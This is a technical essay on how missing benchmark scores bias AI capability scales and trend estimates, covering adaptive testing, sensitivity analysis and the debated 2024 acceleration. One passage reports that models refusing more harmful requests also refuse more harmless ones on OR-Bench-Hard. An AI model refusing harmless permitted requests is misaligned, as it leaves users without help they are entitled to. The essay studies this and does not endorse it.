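Withdrawn models are the hardest obstacle, because evaluators can't run them whatever their budget. Testing a similar model from the same period may help link the benchmarks, but it can't show what the withdrawn model would have scored. Evaluators can at least archive models with downloadable weights and run each new benchmark on a fixed panel of them. This would supply old models' scores on new benchmarks, which are the scores most often missing.

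A hosted model can also change while keeping its name. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that one model's results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, differed on 33.6% of questions from those of two months earlier. They had expected 2.0% from ordinary variation and concluded that the model's behaviour had changed. However, their repeated collections from hosted models differed on a median of 25% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 2.8% on a benchmark with a more stable scoring program, which weakens the evidence for a change. Before running a missing evaluation, it makes sense to rerun some questions the model has already answered, using a stable scorer.

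Differences in test software, or the harness, cause a similar problem. Scores can shift by more than 5 points between harnesses, as mentioned earlier, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite changes of 1 to 3 points between runs even with identical prompts. The evaluator can rerun several evaluations that have published scores on the new harness and use the average change in logits as a correction.

Tool access is harder to correct for. A 2023 model now given a web browser and a code interpreter is a different system from the one its developer released. The evaluator has to decide which system the row represents, and results with and without tools belong in separate columns.

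For *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) spent about $100 to run 29 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks in a day, which is less than 0.03 cents for each of roughly 369,000 answers. Tests where an agent works for hours cost far more, but they rarely need to be run in full. If a model's own strengths and weaknesses add 0.5 logits of noise, a score near 50% has a total error of 0.54 logits with 100 random questions and 0.50 with 1,000. For the same money, ten short runs will therefore usually give more information about a scale than one long run.

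Some tests of dangerous capabilities have private questions because the questions or answers could help someone build a weapon. An outsider can still randomly select which missing evaluations to run, then ask the organisation that holds the test to run all of them and report every score. The organisation should count refusals separately, since a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer.

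### Designs that prevent harmful gaps

An evaluator can plan ahead by having every new model answer a fixed set of questions, called an anchor set, on release. The questions should stay private so that they don't leak, and cover a wide range of difficulty so that the set doesn't saturate. When the set needs replacing, the evaluator should replace part of it at a time and run the old and new questions together on at least one cohort of models.

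In a planned missingness design, the evaluator assigns the remaining tests at random. If each of 60 models takes four of ten benchmarks, the fill rate is only 40%, but any two benchmarks share eight models on average, and the gaps are missing completely at random. Purely random assignment wastes money on tests that a model is almost sure to fail, such as FrontierMath for a very weak model. The evaluator can instead give model-benchmark pairs with distant release dates a 10% chance of being tested and closer pairs a 60% chance. The gaps then depend on release dates, which the evaluator can account for when fitting the scale, and no pair is ruled out in advance.

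Adaptive testing uses a model's earlier answers to choose its next question. Fluid Benchmarking, a method by Hofmann and colleagues, starts with a rough ability estimate, asks the question that is most informative at that ability, updates the estimate and repeats. The team estimated each question's slope and difficulty from the results of 102 earlier models. On the knowledge test MMLU, the method gave steadier results than random questions and better predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark, with a fiftieth as many questions.

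These gaps remain ignorable, even though models of different ability receive different questions, because each choice of question depends only on recorded answers and fixed question parameters. The fit must include every answer that guided a choice. If a developer restarts the test after a bad start and deletes the first attempt, the gaps again depend on answers missing from the data. Jewsbury and colleagues showed that the cohorts must still not be defined by the answers that guided the choices.

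Adaptive data are less suitable for estimating question parameters because each question mostly goes to models with about a 50% chance of answering it correctly, which leaves its slope poorly determined. *Effect of Missing Data in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2014) found that the commercial program WINSTEPS recovered question parameters from sparse adaptive data less well than people had assumed, although a method developed by the testing organisation NWEA performed better. Adding some randomly chosen questions to every adaptive test would test each question on models with a wider range of ability.

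Random selection also compares better with adaptive selection than the headline savings suggest. Spagliardi and colleagues needed only 6 adaptively chosen questions out of 5,694 to reach a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full results of AIR-Bench 2024, a test of responses to risky requests. On SafetyBench, however, adaptive selection reached only 0.82 with 3,000 questions, while random selection passed 0.90 with about 556. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that ten adaptively chosen questions beat ten random ones on three safety benchmarks, but with 50 questions, random selection did at least as well on five of eight. Adaptive selection is most attractive when each question is expensive and the budget allows only a handful.

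### Running a whole matrix or collecting one

These two safety projects also show the benefit of filling the matrix directly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran up to 192 models on eight benchmarks through one service with the same settings. They got responses on every benchmark from 169 models, though scoring program failures reduced this to 134 for some analyses. Spagliardi and colleagues took results for four of their six benchmarks from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, with 77 to 82 models each. They ran the other two themselves on 29 models.

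Spagliardi and colleagues fitted each benchmark separately, so these uneven numbers did not distort their rankings. But they had at most 29 models for comparing any leaderboard benchmark with one of their own. They acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait and leave the question for future work. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could test this because they had scores for 134 models on every benchmark. They found that models which refused more harmful requests on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench also refused more harmless ones on OR-Bench-Hard, so ability on each of the first two benchmarks correlated negatively with ability on the third (−0.67 to −0.77). A single scale fitted to all three would have combined these opposing abilities.

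A self-run matrix has a weakness similar to a staircase's, because it can only include models that someone still hosts. The oldest OpenAI model in this matrix is GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it can't show a trend starting from GPT-2. In a post also titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the researchers warn that future models will need their own calibration.

### Why BenchPress's probes may be poor links

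Zeng and Papailiopoulos propose five benchmarks to run: GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, the programming-contest rating Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. Their low-rank predictor, BenchPress, uses a model's scores on these five to predict the model's other public scores with a median error of 3.93 points. A cheaper set replaces three of the five with Aider Polyglot, MATH-500 and AIME 2026, and has an error of 4.55 points.

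Zeng and Papailiopoulos built each probe set one benchmark at a time, always adding the one that most reduced the error on scores already in the matrix. Most of those scores belong to recent models, so the procedure gives little weight to old models on new benchmarks. The probes also lean towards reasoning and mathematics, while links should cover different skills. They call the sets "snapshot-specific" and recommend repeating the selection for a different matrix.

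A good probe must rank models from the same period correctly, and a good link must also keep the same difficulty from one period to the next. When training raises both newer models' Link scores by 0.4 logits, those scores still perfectly predict the difference between C and D on New, so Link is as good a probe as before. But using it as a link overstates the gap between cohorts by 0.4 logits.

Some probes also cover too narrow a range of ability. Older models would score close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam, and the newest ones get nearly everything right on MATH-500. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are more promising, since they appear in all four ten-benchmark sets that Zeng and Papailiopoulos built, and many models from different years already have scores on them. An evaluator could reasonably run both on every release, provided they correct the scores for guessing and check that neither benchmark's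 difficulty has shifted between cohorts.

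## Testing how far trends depend on the missing scores

Most of the score matrix will stay empty even if an evaluator runs every missing test they can afford. A sensitivity analysis refits the scale under different assumptions about the missing scores and checks which conclusions change. The most consequential conclusion is usually a trend. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes Epoch AI's index as the main way to measure the speed of AI progress for safety thresholds. It quotes Anthropic's threshold, which requires that capabilities advance at double the rate expected without significant AI contributions to research, and that automation is a plausible cause. A 20% error in a slope could change whether such a threshold is judged to have been met.

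### From a biased scale to a wrong date

On the scale that Ho and colleagues fitted, the best models gain 0.55 units a year, so a target 1.65 units away is 3.0 years off. The same bias can move that date a lot or not at all, depending on whether it also affects the distance to the target:

| Error in the scale | Slope per year | Distance to target | Years to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 1.65 | 3.0 |
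| Shrinkage compresses slope and distance by 15% | 0.47 | 1.40 | 3.0 |
| Shrinkage compresses the slope, but the target stays in the old units | 0.47 | 1.65 | 3.5 |
| An inflated link makes the slope 20% steeper | 0.66 | 1.65 | 2.5 |
| The target benchmark's difficulty is 0.3 units too high | 0.55 | 1.95 | 3.5 |

Shrinkage alone hardly affects the date, because it changes the unit of both the target and the speed. It does matter if someone takes the target from an earlier, less compressed fit and the speed from a new one, which can easily happen when they mix published figures from two versions of a scale.

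The inflated link is worse because it makes past progress look faster without a matching increase in the distance still to cover, so the forecast date is too early. In the four-model example, training that raised C and D by 0.4 logits on Link increased the gap between cohorts by 20%, from 2 to 2.4 logits. It also raised New's estimated difficulty by 0.4 logits, so the distance from model D to New stayed at zero.

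These half-year errors are in addition to ordinary statistical uncertainty. Ho and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year for the slope, which puts the target between 2.5 and 3.7 years away. That interval describes the scatter of the models around a straight line and doesn't include the error from a link that shifted every recent model by the same amount.

A claim that progress has sped up depends on the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one. Stretching the whole scale uniformly doesn't change that ratio, but a bias confined to one period does. If inflated links steepen only the later slope by 20%, a true speed-up of 1.6 times will look like 1.92 times.

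### Trends through record-setting models

Ho and colleagues fit their trend only to models that set a record for estimated ability when they came out. This is a natural way to follow the frontier, but it partly selects for models whose ability was overestimated.

Suppose several equally able models come out at about the same time, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 units. On average, the higher of two estimates will be 0.06 units too high, and the highest of eight will be 0.14 too high. If the number of such models grows from two to eight over two years, the estimated frontier rises by 0.09 units from error alone. This is 0.04 units a year, or about 8% of the trend.

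A constant bias would raise the trend line without changing its slope. The slope changes when the bias grows or shrinks over time, and it could do either. More companies now compete at the frontier, and new records are often based on a model's first few scores, both of which steepen the trend. But the oldest models have the least certain estimates, so the early records may be the most inflated, which would flatten it.

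The scores going into the fit can add to the problem. Ho and colleagues' fit keeps each model's highest score across test settings, and *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, points out that Epoch AI's index does the same. A recent model may have results at several levels of reasoning effort, while an older one has a single result. More effort improves scores, so most of the difference is probably real, but the highest of five noisy scores also owes more to luck than a single score does.

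One remedy is to choose the models without looking at their ability estimates. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted trends to record-setters and also to the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and reached the same broad conclusions with both sets. It also interpolated between records day by day, so that a company that split one advance into many small releases wouldn't appear to progress faster. If models have enough scores, researchers can also use half of the benchmarks to identify the record-setters and the other half to estimate their abilities.

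### Shifting the missing scores

Delta adjustment is the most direct way to test an assumption about unseen scores. It fills the gaps with the fit's predictions, adds a shift called delta, and refits. Nguyen, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis for multivariable missing data using multiple imputation*, explain that the observed data can't determine the shift, so the analyst has to supply it. For a score matrix, the steps are:

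1. Fill the gaps repeatedly by multiple imputation, assuming that scores are missing at random.
2. Add the chosen shift, in logits, to the filled scores that are under suspicion.
3. Refit the scale to each completed table and combine the results with Rubin's rules.
4. Repeat with larger shifts until the conclusion changes.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest making at least one filled table for each percent of cases that are incomplete. Almost every model in a score matrix is missing some scores, so that means about a hundred tables.

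The shift at which the conclusion changes is called the tipping point. *Remiod* (2022), a paper on software for clinical trials, calls a result robust if its tipping point is large and implausible. Judging whether a tipping point is plausible is easier than estimating the actual shift. Many people would agree that it is implausible for withheld scores to be 3 logits below prediction, even though few could say whether they are 0.3 or 0.6 logits below.

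In the four-model example, suppose that A and B would do worse on New than the fit predicts:

| Shift for A and B on New | Their scores on New | Gap between cohorts | Gap in difficulty, Old to New |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7%, 11.9% | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| −0.5 | 2.9%, 7.6% | 2.17 | 3.25 |
| −1 | 1.8%, 4.7% | 2.33 | 3.50 |
| −1.5 | 1.1%, 2.9% | 2.50 | 3.75 |

If the conclusion were that the newer models lead by less than 2.5 logits, the tipping point would be −1.5.

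The gap between cohorts moves by only a third of the shift because the refit gives filled-in and measured scores equal weight. In a full table, the gap is the newer models' lead averaged across the three benchmarks. With a shift of −0.5, the lead is 2 on Old, 2 on Link and 2.5 on New, for an average of 2.17. Only the lead on Link comes entirely from measured scores.

In a sparse matrix, this weighting gives invented scores too much influence. Ho and colleagues have 1,324 scores for 6,802 cells, so filling every gap would add 5,478 invented scores and give them four-fifths of the total weight. It is better to fill and shift only the gaps that the audit marked as probably withheld, and leave the others empty. *Sensitivity analysis for nonignorable missing values in blended analysis framework* (2025) does something similar with health records, giving each reason for missing data its own shift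 and varying the shifts to see which ones affect the result.

The shift should also be applied to the source of the error. Suppose A and B would score 0.5 logits below prediction on New because Link overstated the older models' ability by that amount. The true gap between cohorts is then 2.5, and C and D would score 0.5 above prediction on Old. Shifting both sets of filled cells raises the estimated gap only to 2.33, because the faulty Link scores still count for a third of it. The right test is to give Link difficulties that differ by 0.5 between the two cohorts, which moves the gap by the full half logit. When a trend depends on a few links, shifting the links will usually be the more severe test.

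Analysts should choose the range of shifts before seeing the results, because they may otherwise be tempted to stop just short of the tipping point. The *Framework for the Treatment And Reporting of Missing data in Observational Studies* (2020) recommends writing the range into the analysis plan. Its example, a British study with missing data on smoking, used shifts of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and a deliberately extreme 10 in the log-odds, chosen after discussion with experts. A shift of −0.5 lowers a predicted score of 12% to 8%, a shift of −1 lowers it to 5%, and a shift of −10 lowers it to practically zero. If analysts can afford to run the benchmarks for a random sample of the missing scores, the results are a better basis for the range than opinion.

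### Worst-case bounds

Bounds don't require a shift. They show how far the conclusion could move if the missing scores took any possible value. Among the 100 models, the 60 published exam scores average 40%. The other 40 scores could all be 0% or all be 100%, so the overall average must lie between 24% and 64%, whatever we assume about developers.

Such bounds are usually too wide to be useful for a capability scale. If each of the four missing scores in the small example could be anything from 1% to 99%, the gap between cohorts in the completed table could be anything from −2.7 to 3.4 logits, so either cohort could be the stronger one.

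The bounds narrow a lot under the mild assumption that New is at least as hard as Link for the older models and Old is at least as easy as Link for the newer ones. If the missing scores are still kept between 1% and 99%, the gap lies between 1.0 and 3.4. The newer models are then certainly ahead, but their lead could be anywhere from half the fitted value to 70% above it. Bounds on a staircase will often establish the direction of progress but leave its speed uncertain.

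The bounds also narrow if we assume a limit on how many scores developers withheld. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024) assumes that only some cases are missing for reasons connected to the outcome. If developers withheld at most 10 of the 40 missing exam scores and the other 30 would average 40%, the overall average can't be below 36%. The paper also works backwards to find the tipping point, where enough cases are missing for outcome-related reasons to change the conclusion. If withheld scores average 25%, developers would have to have withheld more than 33 of the 40 to bring the overall average below 35%.

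### Simulating a trend with the real gaps

Deleting simulated scores in the pattern of the real gaps shows how well a method recovers the distance between cohorts. The same idea works for trends, if the analyst plants one:

1. Keep the fitted difficulties, slopes and noise, but replace the abilities with values scattered around a straight line in release date.
2. Generate noisy scores and delete those missing from the real matrix, as before.
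3. Run the whole analysis on what remains, including the coverage filter, the choice of record-setters and any search for a change in trend.
4. Repeat a few hundred times, and compare the recovered slopes with the planted one.
5. Count how often the analysis reports an acceleration, since there is none in the planted data.

Repeating the exercise with a second ability, or with low scores removed before fitting, shows what each problem would add.

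Ho and colleagues ran simulations to test whether their method could detect an acceleration, but their simulated data had a different pattern of missing scores. They spread simulated models evenly over a period such as 2020 to 2030, gave each one a random 25% of the benchmarks, and dropped scores outside 5% to 95%. The scores left out by the random draw are missing completely at random, so a three-year-old model was as likely to be given a new benchmark as a model released that week.

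The limits of 5% and 95% removed only a few scores from the corners of the table. If difficulties rise by 0.55 units a year and start 0.5 units above the models, and if every slope is 1, a score falls below 5% only when the model is about four and a half years older than the benchmark. Real evaluators stop testing older models on new benchmarks well before the gap is that large. The simulations therefore never included the staircase pattern of missing scores that release dates produce.

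The simulations also add noise to the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties, but their description mentions none in individual scores. As the four-model example showed, if the scores have no noise and the formula is right, the fit recovers the true values whatever the reason for the missing scores. The simulations are therefore a useful test of how well one can detect a bend in a noisy trend, but they could hardly have revealed a bias from missing scores.

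Even under these easy conditions, the method often raised false alarms. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in speed within two to three months when every model accelerated. But when nothing had accelerated, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. At a 38% false-positive rate, an alarm can multiply the odds of a real acceleration by at most 2.6, which would raise a 50% probability to no more than 72%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for investigation, not to prove them.

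### Leaving out benchmarks

Ho and colleagues also varied the minimum number of benchmarks per model in their real data. The estimated abilities stayed much the same, though a lower minimum let in more outliers. This is some evidence that thinly tested models don't distort the rest of the scale. It is little help in assessing the staircase, because a model with ten scores on new benchmarks links the eras no better than a model with three.

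Their other check was to refit the model 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time. The median slope was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the full fit, and 95% of the slopes lay between 0.43 and 0.64. They don't give the share of benchmarks dropped, which affects how reassuring this result is. If an estimate behaves like a simple average, refits that drop half of the benchmarks at random vary about as much as estimates from fresh samples of benchmarks would, while refits that drop a tenth vary only a third as much.

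In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran the same kind of check on its own version of the index, refitting it 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. By the same reasoning, the resulting error bars would be about half as wide as they should be. Doubling them would correct this, as would resampling benchmarks with replacement.

Random dropping also keeps the staircase pattern, because every refit still has mostly old benchmarks for old models and new ones for new models. Dropping benchmarks by era is a harder test. The analyst groups them by release year, removes one group at a time, checks that the graph is still connected, and refits with the same list of models. If the trend depends on one group, the links those benchmarks provide need checking.

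Ho and colleagues set the scale's unit by WinoGrande's slope, so dropping WinoGrande changes the unit and every slope measured in it. Epoch AI's index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models came out almost 14 months apart, so the index rises about 18 points a year between them regardless of the data. If a new batch of benchmarks changed the relative speed of progress before and after mid-2024, much of the change would show up in the older part of the trend. The ratio of two slopes avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on the unit.

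### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues found that progress accelerated in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold acceleration was just short of the twofold threshold in their test, and it fell to about 1.7-fold when they included the sparse data from before 2023. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a similar change on the index, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, also in April 2024. The 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

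The trend on the index rests on 17 record-setting models, and Epoch AI published their scores, so anyone can repeat the fit and test it. The first three records, from the winter of 2021–22, belong to Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing. Their developers never released them, so outsiders can't fill their gaps, and their 90% intervals are between 27 and 33 points wide. An error in the links to that period would move them all together. The table shows what happens if every model released before GPT-3.5 shifts by the same amount, with the change of trend held in April 2024:

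| Shift in the oldest models | Points a year before April 2024 | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.6 points lower | 14.6 | 14.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 points lower | 10.1 | 15.2 | 1.5 |
| None | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 |
| 1.6 points higher | 7.8 | 15.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 points higher | 6.6 | 15.7 | 2.4 |
| Series starts with GPT-3.5 instead | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 |

The acceleration would vanish only if the three oldest record-setters were all near the bottom of their 90% intervals. But a shift of only 1.6 points, much smaller than the uncertainty, would make it a doubling. So the finding of an acceleration is fairly robust to errors in the oldest scores, but the estimate of its size is not, and can't reliably settle whether it crosses a twofold threshold. Errors in the middle of the series matter much less. Lowering GPT-4's score by four points, to match Epoch AI's estimate for the version released three months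 later, changes the ratio only from 1.85 to 1.9.

None of this tests whether the benchmarks themselves changed. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the acceleration coincided with many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the reasoning models that appeared that year. It reports that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks, or about twice as steep without the penalty that pulls slopes together.

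A false acceleration can appear if models have more than one ability and the mix that the benchmarks measure shifts. Suppose knowledge grew steadily by 0.35 units a year and reasoning by 1.03. A scale that measured only knowledge until April 2024, and both equally afterwards, would show growth of 0.35 units a year and then 0.69, even though neither ability accelerated. Those rates almost exactly match what Ho and colleagues found. Steeper benchmarks alone wouldn't create a false acceleration, because the fit estimates each benchmark's slope.

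Their method is vulnerable to such a shift because it works with whole benchmarks. They point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would roughly double its weight. Mathematics gains weight in the same way when developers and researchers release many similar mathematics benchmarks in one year.

The evidence on this is mixed. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a separate scale built from mathematics questions. The mathematics scale is the most useful of the three because a shift from knowledge to mathematics can't explain acceleration within mathematics. But the essay argues that the mix can shift within a subject too. Among the index's mathematics benchmarks, the only one from before 2024 has a slope 30% to 40% lower than those of the newer ones. The essay makes a similar argument about the time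 horizon, whose shortest tasks come from a different collection from most of the others. The three measures may therefore share a flaw, which would make their agreement weaker evidence of acceleration.

On the fourth measure, WeirdML, Epoch AI found steady progress without acceleration. The essay's explanation predicts this, because a single benchmark can't change its mix in the same way. Another explanation, from Epoch AI, is that recent training has not focused on WeirdML's conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

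Progress in mathematics and programming probably did speed up, and some of the 1.95-fold figure probably reflects the arrival of benchmarks that measure those skills, but it is hard to tell how much from the published fits. An analyst could learn more by refitting with only the benchmarks that have plenty of scores from both before and after April 2024, and by giving each subject the same total weight in every period. A change of benchmarks would be a poor explanation if the ratio stayed near 1.95, but if it fell towards 1.3, most of the apparent speed-up would come from changes in what people chose to test.

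Ho and colleagues look for a single break in the trend, but they acknowledge that real accelerations may be more continuous. A gradual change would be hard to date in any case. Epoch AI's later study compared eight curves by how well each predicted later data. Several accelerating curves did well on the three measures, so the study couldn't determine a growth rate.

### Refitting on dated snapshots

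Epoch AI fits its index to all models jointly, so one model's value can shift when another model gets a new score. An analyst who keeps dated copies of the score matrix can use those shifts as evidence of how far trends depend on the missing scores. *Frontier Lag* provides a copy of the index's benchmark scores from April 2026, stored in a public research archive.

The analyst refits the scale on each old copy of the data and compares the results with today's. If record-setting models tend to lose points in the year after release, their first estimates were too high, and the analyst can subtract the average loss from the latest record before fitting a trend. If an acceleration appears only after a particular batch of benchmarks enters the data, the analyst knows which batch to examine.

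The copies have to be ones saved at the time. Deleting everything released after a certain date from today's matrix is a poor substitute, because it keeps scores that evaluators added to older models later. Those late scores are more common for models that turned out to be important, so the reconstructed matrix makes models look better tested than they were at that date.

Anthropic used this approach when Claude Mythos Preview rose above its earlier trend. It refitted the scale at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. It also removed families of benchmarks and cohorts of models. The system card calls the ratio of slopes relatively stable under these removals, but concludes that the size of the bend varies significantly with changes to the data and method. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks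 as its greatest uncertainty. Most of its several hundred benchmarks are internal, only a few shared tests and models link them to the public scores, and few of the benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

The change in slope also depended heavily on the date chosen for the break. Anthropic tried three dates, and the later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the lowest ratio comes from placing the break at Claude Opus 4.5, with growth rising from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. All three dates are close to the end of the data, so the later slope depends on very few models.

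The earlier trend also has few data points. In Anthropic's figures, quoted in a version of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* on the forum LessWrong, the line through Claude Opus 4.6 is based on eight models and rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of it, while the later Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 was on the steeper trend that began with Mythos Preview by September 2026. A second model on that trend makes it less likely that the first estimate was high by chance, but a faulty link to the older models could have raised both estimates.
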